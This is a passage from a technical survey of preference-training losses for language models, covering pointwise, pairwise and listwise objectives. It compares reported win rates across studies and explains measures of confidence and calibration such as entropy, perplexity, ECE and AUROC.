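(1/T) · P(yⱼ) · [R(x, yⱼ) − R̄], where R̄ = Σᵢ P(yᵢ) · R(x, yᵢ)

A response gains probability if its reward is above the list's current average and loses probability if it is below. With equal shares and rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and at T = 1 the pushes are +0.13, 0 and −0.13. A pointwise policy gradient produces the same changes on average when the policy generates all three responses equally often. Once the shares reach 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the average has risen to 0.73 and the pushes become +0.11, −0.06 and −0.06, so the middle response now loses probability. The average reward is highest when the best response has the whole share, so this listwise loss does nothing to keep probability on a good second choice.

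LIRE's gradient is zero for a list of one because the response's share is always 1, which makes the loss a constant, −R. With two responses, the gradient's size is the product of their shares times the difference in reward, divided by T. The product of the shares is largest when they are equal and small when the policy strongly favours either response. LIRE therefore does little to correct a badly misordered pair, unlike DPO.

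GRPO also subtracts a mean reward, but it uses responses the policy has just generated and takes a plain mean instead of a weighted one. LIRE's list is fixed, so LIRE has to weight each response by how likely the policy now is to generate it. GRPO doesn't need these weights because likely responses already appear more often in its group. If every response in the group earns the same reward, GRPO makes no update, and neither does LIRE when its list has only one response.

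### What a list adds and what ranks leave out

Pairwise training data often starts as a list of ranked or scored responses. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, collected full rankings and split them into all possible pairs. Many academic studies score several responses and keep only the best and the worst. This discards the graded order of the responses in between, including the information that several responses were acceptable.

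Splitting a ranking into all its pairs keeps the order, but treating the pairs as independent counts one rater's judgement as if it were several. If A, B and C have equal scores, the Plackett-Luce model gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives each ranking only 1/8. The remaining 1/4 goes to two cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain.

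*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for lists, close to the hypothesis about confidence. It describes a preference pair as a target distribution with 100% on the preferred response and 0% on the other, which has zero entropy, and argues that a list's target can give weight to several good responses. The softmax loss does allow such a target, but the zero entropy comes from the hard label, not from the number of responses. A pairwise logistic loss can also train on a pair labeled 60% to 40%, and a single Plackett-Luce ranking of eight responses also has zero entropy, because it puts all its weight on one of 40,320 possible orders.

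Rank-only losses also ignore the size of the differences between labels and force an order on tied responses. The table shows the push on the best response in each of Liu and colleagues' two lists of labels at the start of training, when all scores are zero and all shares are equal. The figures for different methods are on different scales, so the useful comparison is between the two lists within each method.

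| Method | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| LambdaLoss, ties broken in label order | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| LIRE, raw rewards, T = 1 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| GRPO | 1.22 | 1.22 |

GRPO starts from numerical rewards but loses their scale when it divides by their standard deviation, so a trivial difference in quality leads to as strong an update as a large one. LIRE and the softmax loss keep the scale, so they barely change the model when the responses are nearly equal. For a prompt with several equally good answers, whether the loss keeps the scale matters more than whether it is listwise or pairwise.

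In PRO, Song and colleagues tried to restore the missing information by multiplying the scores at each stage by gaps in reward, so that training pushes a slightly worse response down less than a much worse one. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the first stage multiplies their scores by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Because the multipliers differ, adding the same amount to every score no longer cancels out.

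### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods change the model of how people choose. Tang and Feng's framework, ranked choice preference optimization, works with any model that predicts choices from the responses' rewards alone. If a rater ranks only the best k responses, their version of the Plackett-Luce loss stops after k stages, or after one stage if the rater names only the best response, so the remaining responses don't need to be ranked.

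Their second choice model, Mallows-RMJ, assumes that each prompt has one central ranking and that other rankings become exponentially less likely with distance from it. When the rater names only the best response, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ σ(sᵢ − s_best)

summed over the other responses. This is a smooth count of how many responses score above the one that the rater chose. At scores of 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39. Each term can never exceed 1, so a hopelessly misordered pair adds little to the gradient, and one wrong label can do only limited damage. A factor in front of the sum also gives less weight to prompts on which rankings vary widely. Like the Plackett-Luce loss, this one depends only on differences between scores.

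*MoPLEx* (2026) addresses disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose half of them rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. The best single Plackett-Luce model gives each ranking a probability of only 17.2%, barely above the 16.7% of random guessing. *MoPLEx* instead fits a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models, which could give each ranking nearly 50%. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which model produced each ranking and updating the models. A mixture of k models over m responses needs k × m passes through a language model at each step. To reduce this computation, *MoPLEx* computes the exact output for a few anchor responses and approximates the others from them.

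Sun and colleagues also address disagreement, but between criteria rather than raters. Their method, λ-DPO, builds a target distribution for each criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, and trains on a weighted mixture of them with the softmax loss. If helpfulness gives targets of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and honesty gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, equal weights produce 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so the first two responses tie. Sun and colleagues draw the weights at random during training and say that users can later change them to adjust the model's behavior. But in the loss as they write it, the policy doesn't receive the weights as an input. Since the loss is linear in the weights, drawing them at random then has the same average effect as training on one fixed mixture.

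Anchored direct preference optimization (ADPO; Wang, 2025) also matches a target distribution over the list. "Anchored" means that the loss uses the change in log-probability from a reference policy, as the score s already does. Wang tested ADPO on synthetic choices among four items, using networks of at most 260,000 parameters, and measured the share of probability that each trained network gave to the truly best item. ADPO beat "standard DPO" by 12% to 79%, but this baseline leaves out the reference policy that real DPO includes. The anchored methods also used a reference network pretrained on clean data, while the training labels were noisy. Wang reports that listwise versions came first in nine of twelve settings, but the paper's results table shows seven, counting the best of three listwise versions in each setting. The measure favours concentration on one item, so these results don't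 show whether listwise training preserves alternatives.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the Plackett-Luce model and assume that the observed ranking may be wrong. Their loss is

(1 − ρ) · (loss for the observed ranking) + ρ · (loss for the worst possible ranking)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to distrust the label. Finding the worst ranking would seem to require checking every order, but Wu and colleagues prove that it is always the policy's own order reversed, from lowest score to highest. One sort finds it.

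The added term in effect penalizes large gaps between scores. When ρ is 0.1 and the policy already ranks the responses correctly, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 1.02. Doubling the gaps, to 4, 2 and 0, lowers the loss to 0.87, but tripling the original gaps brings it back up to 1.00. The ordinary Plackett-Luce loss would keep falling, from 0.72 to 0.27 to 0.10. The protection against overconfident scores comes from explicitly allowing for wrong labels, and it also works with two responses. Wu and colleagues report that the change does little harm when labels are clean and helps most when noise corrupts the top of the ranking.

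Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, depart furthest from the Plackett-Luce model. Their method, f-RPO, defines one distribution that favours highly ranked responses and another that favours low-ranked ones, then trains the scores to tell them apart. The "f" refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. For three responses and the measure called total variation, their default weights reduce the loss to

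½ · [−(2/3) · σ(s_A) − (1/9) · σ(s_B) + (7/9) · σ(s_C)]

The loss has a separate term for each response and never subtracts one score from another. In the shift test, adding 5 to scores of 2, 1 and 0 changes the loss from −0.14 to −0.002, so the level of the scores matters again. How training moves a response's score depends on that score and on the response's rank, which is fixed before training. Gao and colleagues classify a loss by what its update needs, and by that criterion this is a pointwise loss applied to ranked data. For two responses, the link to pointwise training is explicit, because Haldar and colleagues describe KTO as the total-variation case of the same framework.

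Models were trained with f-RPO or listwise DPO on rankings of five responses, and another language model judged their answers against those of their untrained base models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters won 81% of comparisons after training with the total-variation version of f-RPO and 57% after listwise DPO. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 55% and 49%. In a smaller Qwen model, the correlation between the model's probabilities and the ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.10 after pairwise DPO, 0.11 after listwise DPO and 0.15 after the total-variation version. Switching from pairs to a Plackett-Luce ranking raised this correlation less than switching to a loss that treats each ranked response separately.

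## Which objective gives better answers

Most experiments that compare preference-training losses measure how good the answers are. An evaluator has a trained model answer a set of prompts, then asks a judge whether each answer is better than a fixed alternative, such as a human-written answer. The judge may be a human rater, a reward model or another language model. The model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer.

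Win rate does not measure how confident a model is. Suppose a prompt has twenty equally good answers. One policy always writes the same one, and another writes each of the twenty 5% of the time. If each policy gives one answer per prompt, both have the same expected win rate. Answer quality still matters when choosing a loss, because preserving a variety of answers would not make up for lower quality.

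### Seven losses on the same responses

Liu and colleagues compared pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses on the same lists of eight responses. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying to requests for help in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. Two judges compared each policy's answer with the example answer in the dataset. The first was the 11-billion-parameter model that had labelled the training responses. On held-out human comparisons, it picked the preferred response 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue. The second was Google's PaLM 2, which they added because a policy can learn to exploit the model that labels its training data.

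| Loss | Family | Summaries, labelling model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, labelling model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Pointwise | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Pointwise | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Listwise | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Hinge | Pairwise | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Logistic (DPO) | Pairwise | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
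| Plackett-Luce | Listwise | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | Listwise | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The hinge loss resembles DPO but stops pushing once the preferred response's score leads by 1.

Both pointwise losses came last, but listwise losses did not consistently beat pairwise ones. The plain Plackett-Luce loss matched DPO on summaries and scored slightly lower on dialogue, and the softmax loss scored far below both. Only LambdaLoss beat DPO, and on summaries its lead with PaLM 2 as judge was within the margin of error. Losses within the same family also differed widely. On dialogue, with the labelling model as judge, the two pointwise losses were 14 points apart, while the listwise softmax loss beat the better pointwise loss by only 2 points.

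Liu and colleagues conclude that pointwise label values are not enough without preference information. They attribute the Plackett-Luce result to the fact that this loss ignores label size. They also suggest that the softmax loss works best when most labels are zero, as with clicks on search results, whereas every response here had a substantial label. These explanations are plausible but incomplete, because DPO also ignores label size, yet it beat squared error, the sigmoid loss and the softmax loss, which all use it.

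The pointwise losses probably did worse partly because of the level at which they set the scores. Squared error favors making even below-average responses more likely, whereas the sigmoid loss makes them less likely and did better on both tasks. The experiment also used the same beta, 0.05, and the same learning rate for all seven losses, although the same beta can imply very different changes in probability under different losses. Tuning both settings separately for each loss might have narrowed the gap.

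Human raters also preferred LambdaLoss to DPO and the Plackett-Luce loss. When they compared summaries from three policies, they chose the LambdaLoss policy's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and the Plackett-Luce policy's 16%, with no majority choice in the remaining cases. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. LambdaLoss's lead over DPO on summaries was smaller with an 11-billion-parameter policy, at 27% to 25%.

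Another test used OpenAssistant, a dataset where people ranked three responses to each prompt. LambdaLoss won 27.1% of comparisons with the example answers, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LambdaLoss led DPO by the equivalent of two or three prompts.

Longer lists helped more consistently than listwise losses did. On the summaries, most methods, including DPO applied to every pair, improved when Liu and colleagues trained with more than two responses per prompt. Only LambdaLoss kept improving reliably as the lists grew.

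### Pairwise and pointwise losses after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise and pointwise losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Every method started from a fine-tuned model and trained on the same fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of beta and usually several learning rates, then compared the best results. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

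Four of the methods were pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. Each uses the difference between two scores, though they define the score or the target gap differently. Gorbatovski and colleagues classify the other four, NCA, APO-Zero, ASFT and Cal-DPO, as pointwise. However, Cal-DPO's loss, in the form they give, is a hybrid because it adds a squared-error target for each score to DPO's pairwise term.

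Tuning beta helped pointwise ASFT much more than pairwise ORPO. Both methods score a response by the odds that the model writes it, π/(1 − π), where π is a probability adjusted for length. Neither originally had a beta, which amounts to fixing it at 1. On Reddit summaries, tuning beta raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points, to 90.2%, and ASFT's by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. These gains imply that ORPO's lead shrank from about 39 points to 3. A large pointwise deficit at a single beta, like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment, may therefore be due more to the choice of beta than to the loss.

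The next table gives the average of the four methods in each group, calculated from their best results.

| Model and task | Measure | Before preference training | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries | Win rate | 35.6% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3B, general instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama 8B, general instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | 10.3% | 27.7% | 22.6% |
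| Qwen 7B, mathematics | Correct answers | 22.2% | 29.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics | Correct answers | 24.0% | 32.3% | 30.8% |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge answers to a set of instructions, and the figures here are corrected for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. The mathematics benchmarks don't require a language model judge, because a program can check the final answers.

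The gap was clearest for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every pairwise method scored between 26.8% and 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and every pointwise method between 20.8% and 23.2%. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the predicted result, with all four pairwise methods above all four pointwise ones, would happen by chance once in 70 times. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts on which the models always took their most probable token. Such a test uses one answer per prompt, so it cannot show whether a model can still produce others.

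The gap almost disappeared on summaries, where the best method was the pointwise APO-Zero at 92.6%. For the 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions, the gap was half a point on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 points on Arena-Hard. The groups were level on MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers to 80 open-ended questions. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the two groups as comparable on mathematics at 7 billion parameters and clearly separated only at 14 billion.

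Comparing whole methods can confuse the effect of the loss's form with the effect of the score's definition. ORPO and ASFT allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same score, and only ORPO subtracts one score from the other. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ORPO reached 28.3% and ASFT 20.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues made two more such pairs, using scores from other published methods. On mathematics at 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version scored 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2% in one pair, and 28.4% and 27.5% in the other. At 7 billion parameters, the pairwise versions led by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. Switching between the odds score and the usual log-ratio score had no consistent effect in either the pairwise or the pointwise methods.

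Other choices in the training procedure can matter more than the form of the loss. ORPO normally combines preference training with imitation of the preferred responses. When Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the imitation into a separate, earlier stage, ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 14.8% to 24.1%. That gain is larger than the average advantage of pairwise objectives.

### The prompt-level offset

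Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what each loss requires beyond ranking responses correctly. A prompt's offset is the average score of all its training responses. A pairwise loss doesn't change when every score for a prompt shifts by the same amount, so its gradients with respect to those scores always sum to zero. A pointwise loss usually does change, so its gradients can have a nonzero sum, which tends to move the offset.

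Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 0.5 and −0.5 on one prompt, and 3 and 2 on another, so the preferred response leads by 1 on both. The pointwise loss here is the sigmoid loss with a label of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one.

| Scores | DPO pushes | Pointwise pushes | Pointwise total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | +0.27 and −0.27 | +0.38 and −0.38 | 0 |
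| 3 and 2 | +0.27 and −0.27 | +0.05 and −0.88 | −0.83 |

DPO treats the prompts identically. The pointwise loss mostly lowers the score of the rejected response on the second prompt, even though that prompt's responses are already ranked correctly.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this extra work matters when the network has limited capacity. A pointwise loss uses some of that capacity to correct offsets, leaving less for pairs that are still in the wrong order. If the task is very hard for the model, neither kind of loss helps much. If it is easy, the network can correct the offsets and order the responses too. The gap between the two kinds of loss should be widest at intermediate difficulty, which is where the researchers place the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on general instructions.

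They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 2,000 prompts. Each prompt was a random number between 0 and 1 with two numbers as responses, and the larger response was almost always preferred. In one version of the data, they added 0.9 to both responses whenever the prompt was below 0.5. A small network scored each response from the prompt and that response. Without the offset, every loss reached the same accuracy at each network size. With it, the losses were hard to tell apart for a network with one hidden unit, pairwise losses were the most accurate with three, and the results converged above four.

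The artificial problem makes the pairwise task very easy. A network could rank every pair correctly by returning each response's own number as its score, because the added 0.9 never changes which response is larger. A pointwise loss also requires the network to undo the 0.9. The experiment shows that offsets can produce this pattern, but not that they cause it in language models.

Measurements on the trained language models give some direct support for this explanation. Gorbatovski and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this share was higher after pairwise training, as the explanation predicts, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed.

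The limits of the tests could also explain part of the pattern, and more simply. Nearly every method wins over 90% of comparisons on the summaries, which leaves little room to show a difference, and where every method scores around 11%, small differences are hard to separate from noise. The largest gaps would therefore appear at intermediate difficulty even if network capacity played no part. The capacity explanation also doesn't predict which combinations of model and task count as intermediate.

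Correcting the offset may still be useful, because a pairwise loss lets all the training responses become less likely together. NCA counters this for preferred responses, but this did not give better answers on the 8-billion-parameter model, where NCA scored 23.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 26.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the offset is useful, and they limit their explanation to training on fixed data. It may not hold for methods such as PPO and GRPO, which train on responses the policy has just generated.

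### Listwise losses against pairwise ones

Zhu and colleagues report some of the strongest results for a listwise method, their own LIRE. They trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used two reward models to compare its answers with human-written ones, averaging the results. On Anthropic's dialogue data, win rates were 62.9% after further supervised fine-tuning, 63.6% after PPO, 72.8% after DPO and 76.5% after LIRE. PRO, which uses a Plackett-Luce ranking loss, came last at 59.3%.

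These figures provide little evidence about the value of lists, because the training data had only two responses per prompt. With two responses, LIRE is a pairwise method that weights each pair by the difference in reward. Its lead over DPO may come from that weighting, the use of numerical rewards or the choice of settings. Zhu and colleagues generally used the settings in the official code for the competing methods and did not tune each one, as Gorbatovski and colleagues later did.

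One of the two judges was also the reward model used to train LIRE, a problem that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. On dialogue, the independent judge gave the highest average reward, 0.098, to SLiC-HF, a pairwise method with a hinge loss. LIRE scored 0.056 and DPO scored 0.023. On summaries, LIRE came first with both judges. In a comparison with 50 questions and about four raters, the raters preferred LIRE's dialogue answers to DPO's 52% of the time, which is too close to an even split to establish a difference.

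PPO, the pointwise method in the comparison, barely improved on supervised fine-tuning in the dialogue test. It did better on unfamiliar questions in MT-Bench, where its total score was 342 against 347 for LIRE.

Zhu and colleagues also trained four of the methods with additional responses from Alpaca. The table shows win rates averaged over the same two kinds of judge.

| Method | Family | Dialogue, 2 responses | Dialogue, 6 responses | Summaries, 2 responses | Summaries, 3 responses |
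|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 72.8% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 67.5% |
| RRHF | Pairwise | 65.3% | 69.7% | 46.7% | 66.5% |
| PRO | Listwise | 59.3% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 52.4% |
| LIRE | Listwise | 76.5% | 78.0% | 70.2% | 73.1% |

RRHF is another pairwise method with a hinge loss. On summaries, adding one response per prompt helped the pairwise methods more than the listwise ones. RRHF gained 20 points and DPO gained 8, while LIRE gained 3 and PRO gained 2. Comparing LIRE on three responses with DPO on two would have shown a gap of 13 points, more than half of it due to the extra response.

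Extra responses may also protect against breakdowns in training. When Zhu and colleagues used LIRE with two responses to train a Llama 2 model that had not been instruction-tuned, the model sometimes produced repeated, meaningless words. They did not see this when they used more responses or started from Alpaca, which had already been fine-tuned.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, compared their method, PPA, with other pairwise and listwise losses, but not with a pointwise loss. PPA trains the policy to maximise a smooth approximation of normalised discounted cumulative gain, which is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of the policy's ranking divided by the highest DCG that any order could achieve. They used Qwen2, a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. They gathered eight responses to each prompt, labelled them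 with the reward model ArmoRM, and held the list length fixed for most of the comparison.

Win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, averaged over four tests, were 60.2% for PPA and 59.7% for the pairwise SLiC loss. LambdaLoss reached 58.8%, DPO on all pairs 58.7%, and the Plackett-Luce loss 58.2%. DPO trained on a single pair per prompt had the lowest rate, 57.1%. Training DPO on all pairs instead of one raised its win rate by 1.6 points, while replacing all-pairs DPO with LambdaLoss added only 0.2.

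Zhao and colleagues report an average of 59.3% for ApproxNDCG, a second approximation of the same ranking measure, but its four scores actually average 58.5%, slightly below all-pairs DPO. PPA's lead over SLiC was half a point, and it scored slightly lower than SLiC on MT-Bench. One of the four tests used ArmoRM, which had labelled the training data, as the judge. The other three used different judges to reduce the risk of rewarding policies that had merely learned ArmoRM's preferences.

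PPA consistently outperformed the other methods when lists had more than four responses, and its own results improved as the lists grew. Zhao and colleagues attribute its advantage partly to the fact that pairwise training can push good responses down. When the second-best of eight responses is paired with the best, DPO treats it as the rejected response and pushes it down. But it is the preferred response in its six other pairs, which push it up, so the argument applies more strongly to datasets that keep only the top two responses than to training on every pair.

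Tang and Feng likewise report that ranked-choice training can beat pairwise methods. Their Mallows-RMJ loss differs from DPO both in how it models people's choices and in how many responses it can use, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training on a list.

### Why the results differ

Increasing model size can narrow or widen the gap between two losses. Human raters' preference for LambdaLoss over DPO nearly vanished when Liu and colleagues moved from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. But the advantage of pairwise over pointwise losses grew when Gorbatovski and colleagues used larger models on general instructions and mathematics. A comparison of two losses at one model size is therefore weak evidence about how they compare at another.

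The kind of label also matters. When the data contain only a preferred and a rejected response, a pointwise loss treats the rejected one as bad in itself. If both responses are much better than what the reference policy usually writes, the exact solution of the RLHF problem would make both more likely, but a pointwise loss with labels of 1 and 0 pushes down the probability of the rejected one. DPO requires only that the preferred response gain more than the rejected one. Graded labels can avoid this mistake if the loss uses the right threshold.

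A poor result for one pointwise loss does not necessarily apply to others. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, the loss that treated each ranked response separately beat listwise DPO. It used each response's rank among five responses, which is more informative than a label of preferred or rejected. The amount of information in the labels and the way the loss combines the scores can therefore have opposite effects on the results.

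The choice of loss mattered least in Ma and colleagues' study of personalised generation, where the trained network only picks among responses that a language model has already written. The network's scores are not tied to probabilities that must sum to one, so raising one response's score does not lower the others. Only the order of the scores affects which response the user sees.

Ma and colleagues rescaled the targets for each prompt, which also gave every prompt the same average target, so the pointwise loss had no such offsets to learn. If the offset explanation is right, this rescaling should also narrow the gap when the trained model writes the answers itself. None of these experiments tests that directly.

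## What "confident", "coherent" and "narrow" mean

Win rate does not measure confidence, so testing whether pointwise training makes a policy more confident requires a separate measurement. Researchers use "confident" for at least five quantities, and a policy can be high on one and low on another.

### Five measures of confidence

Entropy shows how widely a policy spreads its probability over the next token:

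H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If one token has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Exponentiating the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) averages the entropy over a response before exponentiating and calls the result the branching factor. Alignment typically cut it by a factor of 2 to 5. In the most extreme case, it fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

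*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) applies the same measure to Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with and without alignment. Such comparisons cover all of alignment training, so they cannot show whether any one loss caused the fall in branching factor. The aligned models also received their prompts in an official chat format, and extra information in a prompt can lower the branching factor by itself.

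Perplexity applies the same idea to a particular text. For a response of K tokens, it is

Perplexity(y|x) = exp(−(1/K) · log π(y|x))

Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 have a perplexity of 3.16. What perplexity measures depends on who wrote the text. On a policy's own outputs, the logarithm of perplexity closely tracks entropy, as *LLM Probability Concentration* confirms. On human text, perplexity measures how well the policy predicts what people write. Suppose people open half of their messages with "Hello" and half with "Hi". A policy that does the same has a perplexity of 2 on both its own greetings and human ones. A policy that writes "Hello" 99% of the time and "Hi" 1% of the time has a perplexity of 1.06 on its own greetings and about 10 on human ones.

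A third measure is confidence in the final answer, however it is worded. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 responses to a question, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. If 45 of the 50 give Paris as the capital of France, the confidence is 0.9. A policy with ten equally likely ways of writing "Paris" has an answer confidence of 1, although its entropy over whole responses is 2.30. For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can skip the sampling and divide the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all the letters on offer.

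The score margin, s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻), expresses confidence about which of two responses is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 2 means an 88% chance that a rater prefers y⁺. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, point out that only an infinite margin can fit a label that treats the preference as certain. They use softer targets based on the gap in quality. In their example, responses rated 10 and 1 get a target of 95%, and responses rated 10 and 7 get 70%.

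The margin can grow while both responses become less probable, so a policy with a large margin may still be unlikely to write the better response.

Chatbot users usually can't see these numbers and can only ask the model how sure it is. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions in 12 datasets. They got more useful estimates by asking a model which of two questions it was more confident about, then combining many such comparisons with methods such as the Bradley-Terry model.

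Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a measure between stated and computed confidence. They ask the model whether its answer is correct, then calculate confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No" instead of using the written reply. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

### Confidence and calibration

A policy is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it puts 95% on each of 1,000 answers and 950 are right, it is both confident and calibrated. If only 700 are right, it is just as confident but badly calibrated. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

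ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 70% of them are right, and another 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. Shrivastava and colleagues note that a model that is right half the time can reach a perfect ECE by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

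Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them 70% probability but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673 without any new knowledge, and long training should make such easy improvements. The argument applies to any training that minimises −log π(y|x), including supervised fine-tuning, the simplest pointwise method. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO.

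The argument also requires that the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write, which is difficult when it has to reason first. Base models that reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics were underconfident: their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it in only a weak plurality of samples. Concentrating probability on that answer would have improved their calibration.

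### Calibration after preference tuning

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF, and later work has found the same pattern in smaller open models. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, whereas many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version then trained further with DPO.

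Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured an ECE of 0.14 to 0.20 on multiple-choice questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one aligned with RLHF and three with DPO. The researchers chose these models partly for their poor calibration, so the figures are higher than is typical. The official 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did reasonably well in their tests.

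They blame preference collapse, in which a policy favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. If 60% of raters prefer one response to another, a collapsed policy might produce it in 95% of the cases where it produces either one. The RLHF optimum with a small beta has this property by design, so this kind of collapse can occur without a pointwise loss. Good alignment doesn't seem to depend on collapse either. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on question-answer data lowered the ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07, and judges rated the models' general answers about as highly as before.

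Xie and colleagues come closest to comparing the loss families. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already undergone reinforcement learning, on the same seven tasks in three ways. The family labels in the table follow Gao and colleagues' criterion.

| Training | Family | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Pointwise | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
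| DPO | Pairwise | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | Listwise | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

The pointwise method, supervised fine-tuning, was by far the best calibrated. ECE fell under both DPO and GRPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, yet Xie and colleagues conclude that both methods degrade the reliability of confidence. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's accuracy and its confidence. Because the starting model was already overconfident, the experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning repairs calibration than that DPO and GRPO damage it.

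This comparison of supervised fine-tuning with GRPO is also weak evidence about pointwise preference losses in general. Supervised fine-tuning imitated correct answers, while GRPO maximised a reward, as a pointwise policy gradient also would. That difference probably matters more than how many responses each update compared.

Xie and colleagues showed a practical effect of calibration by letting the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% of questions to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%.

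### Calibrated scores in ranking

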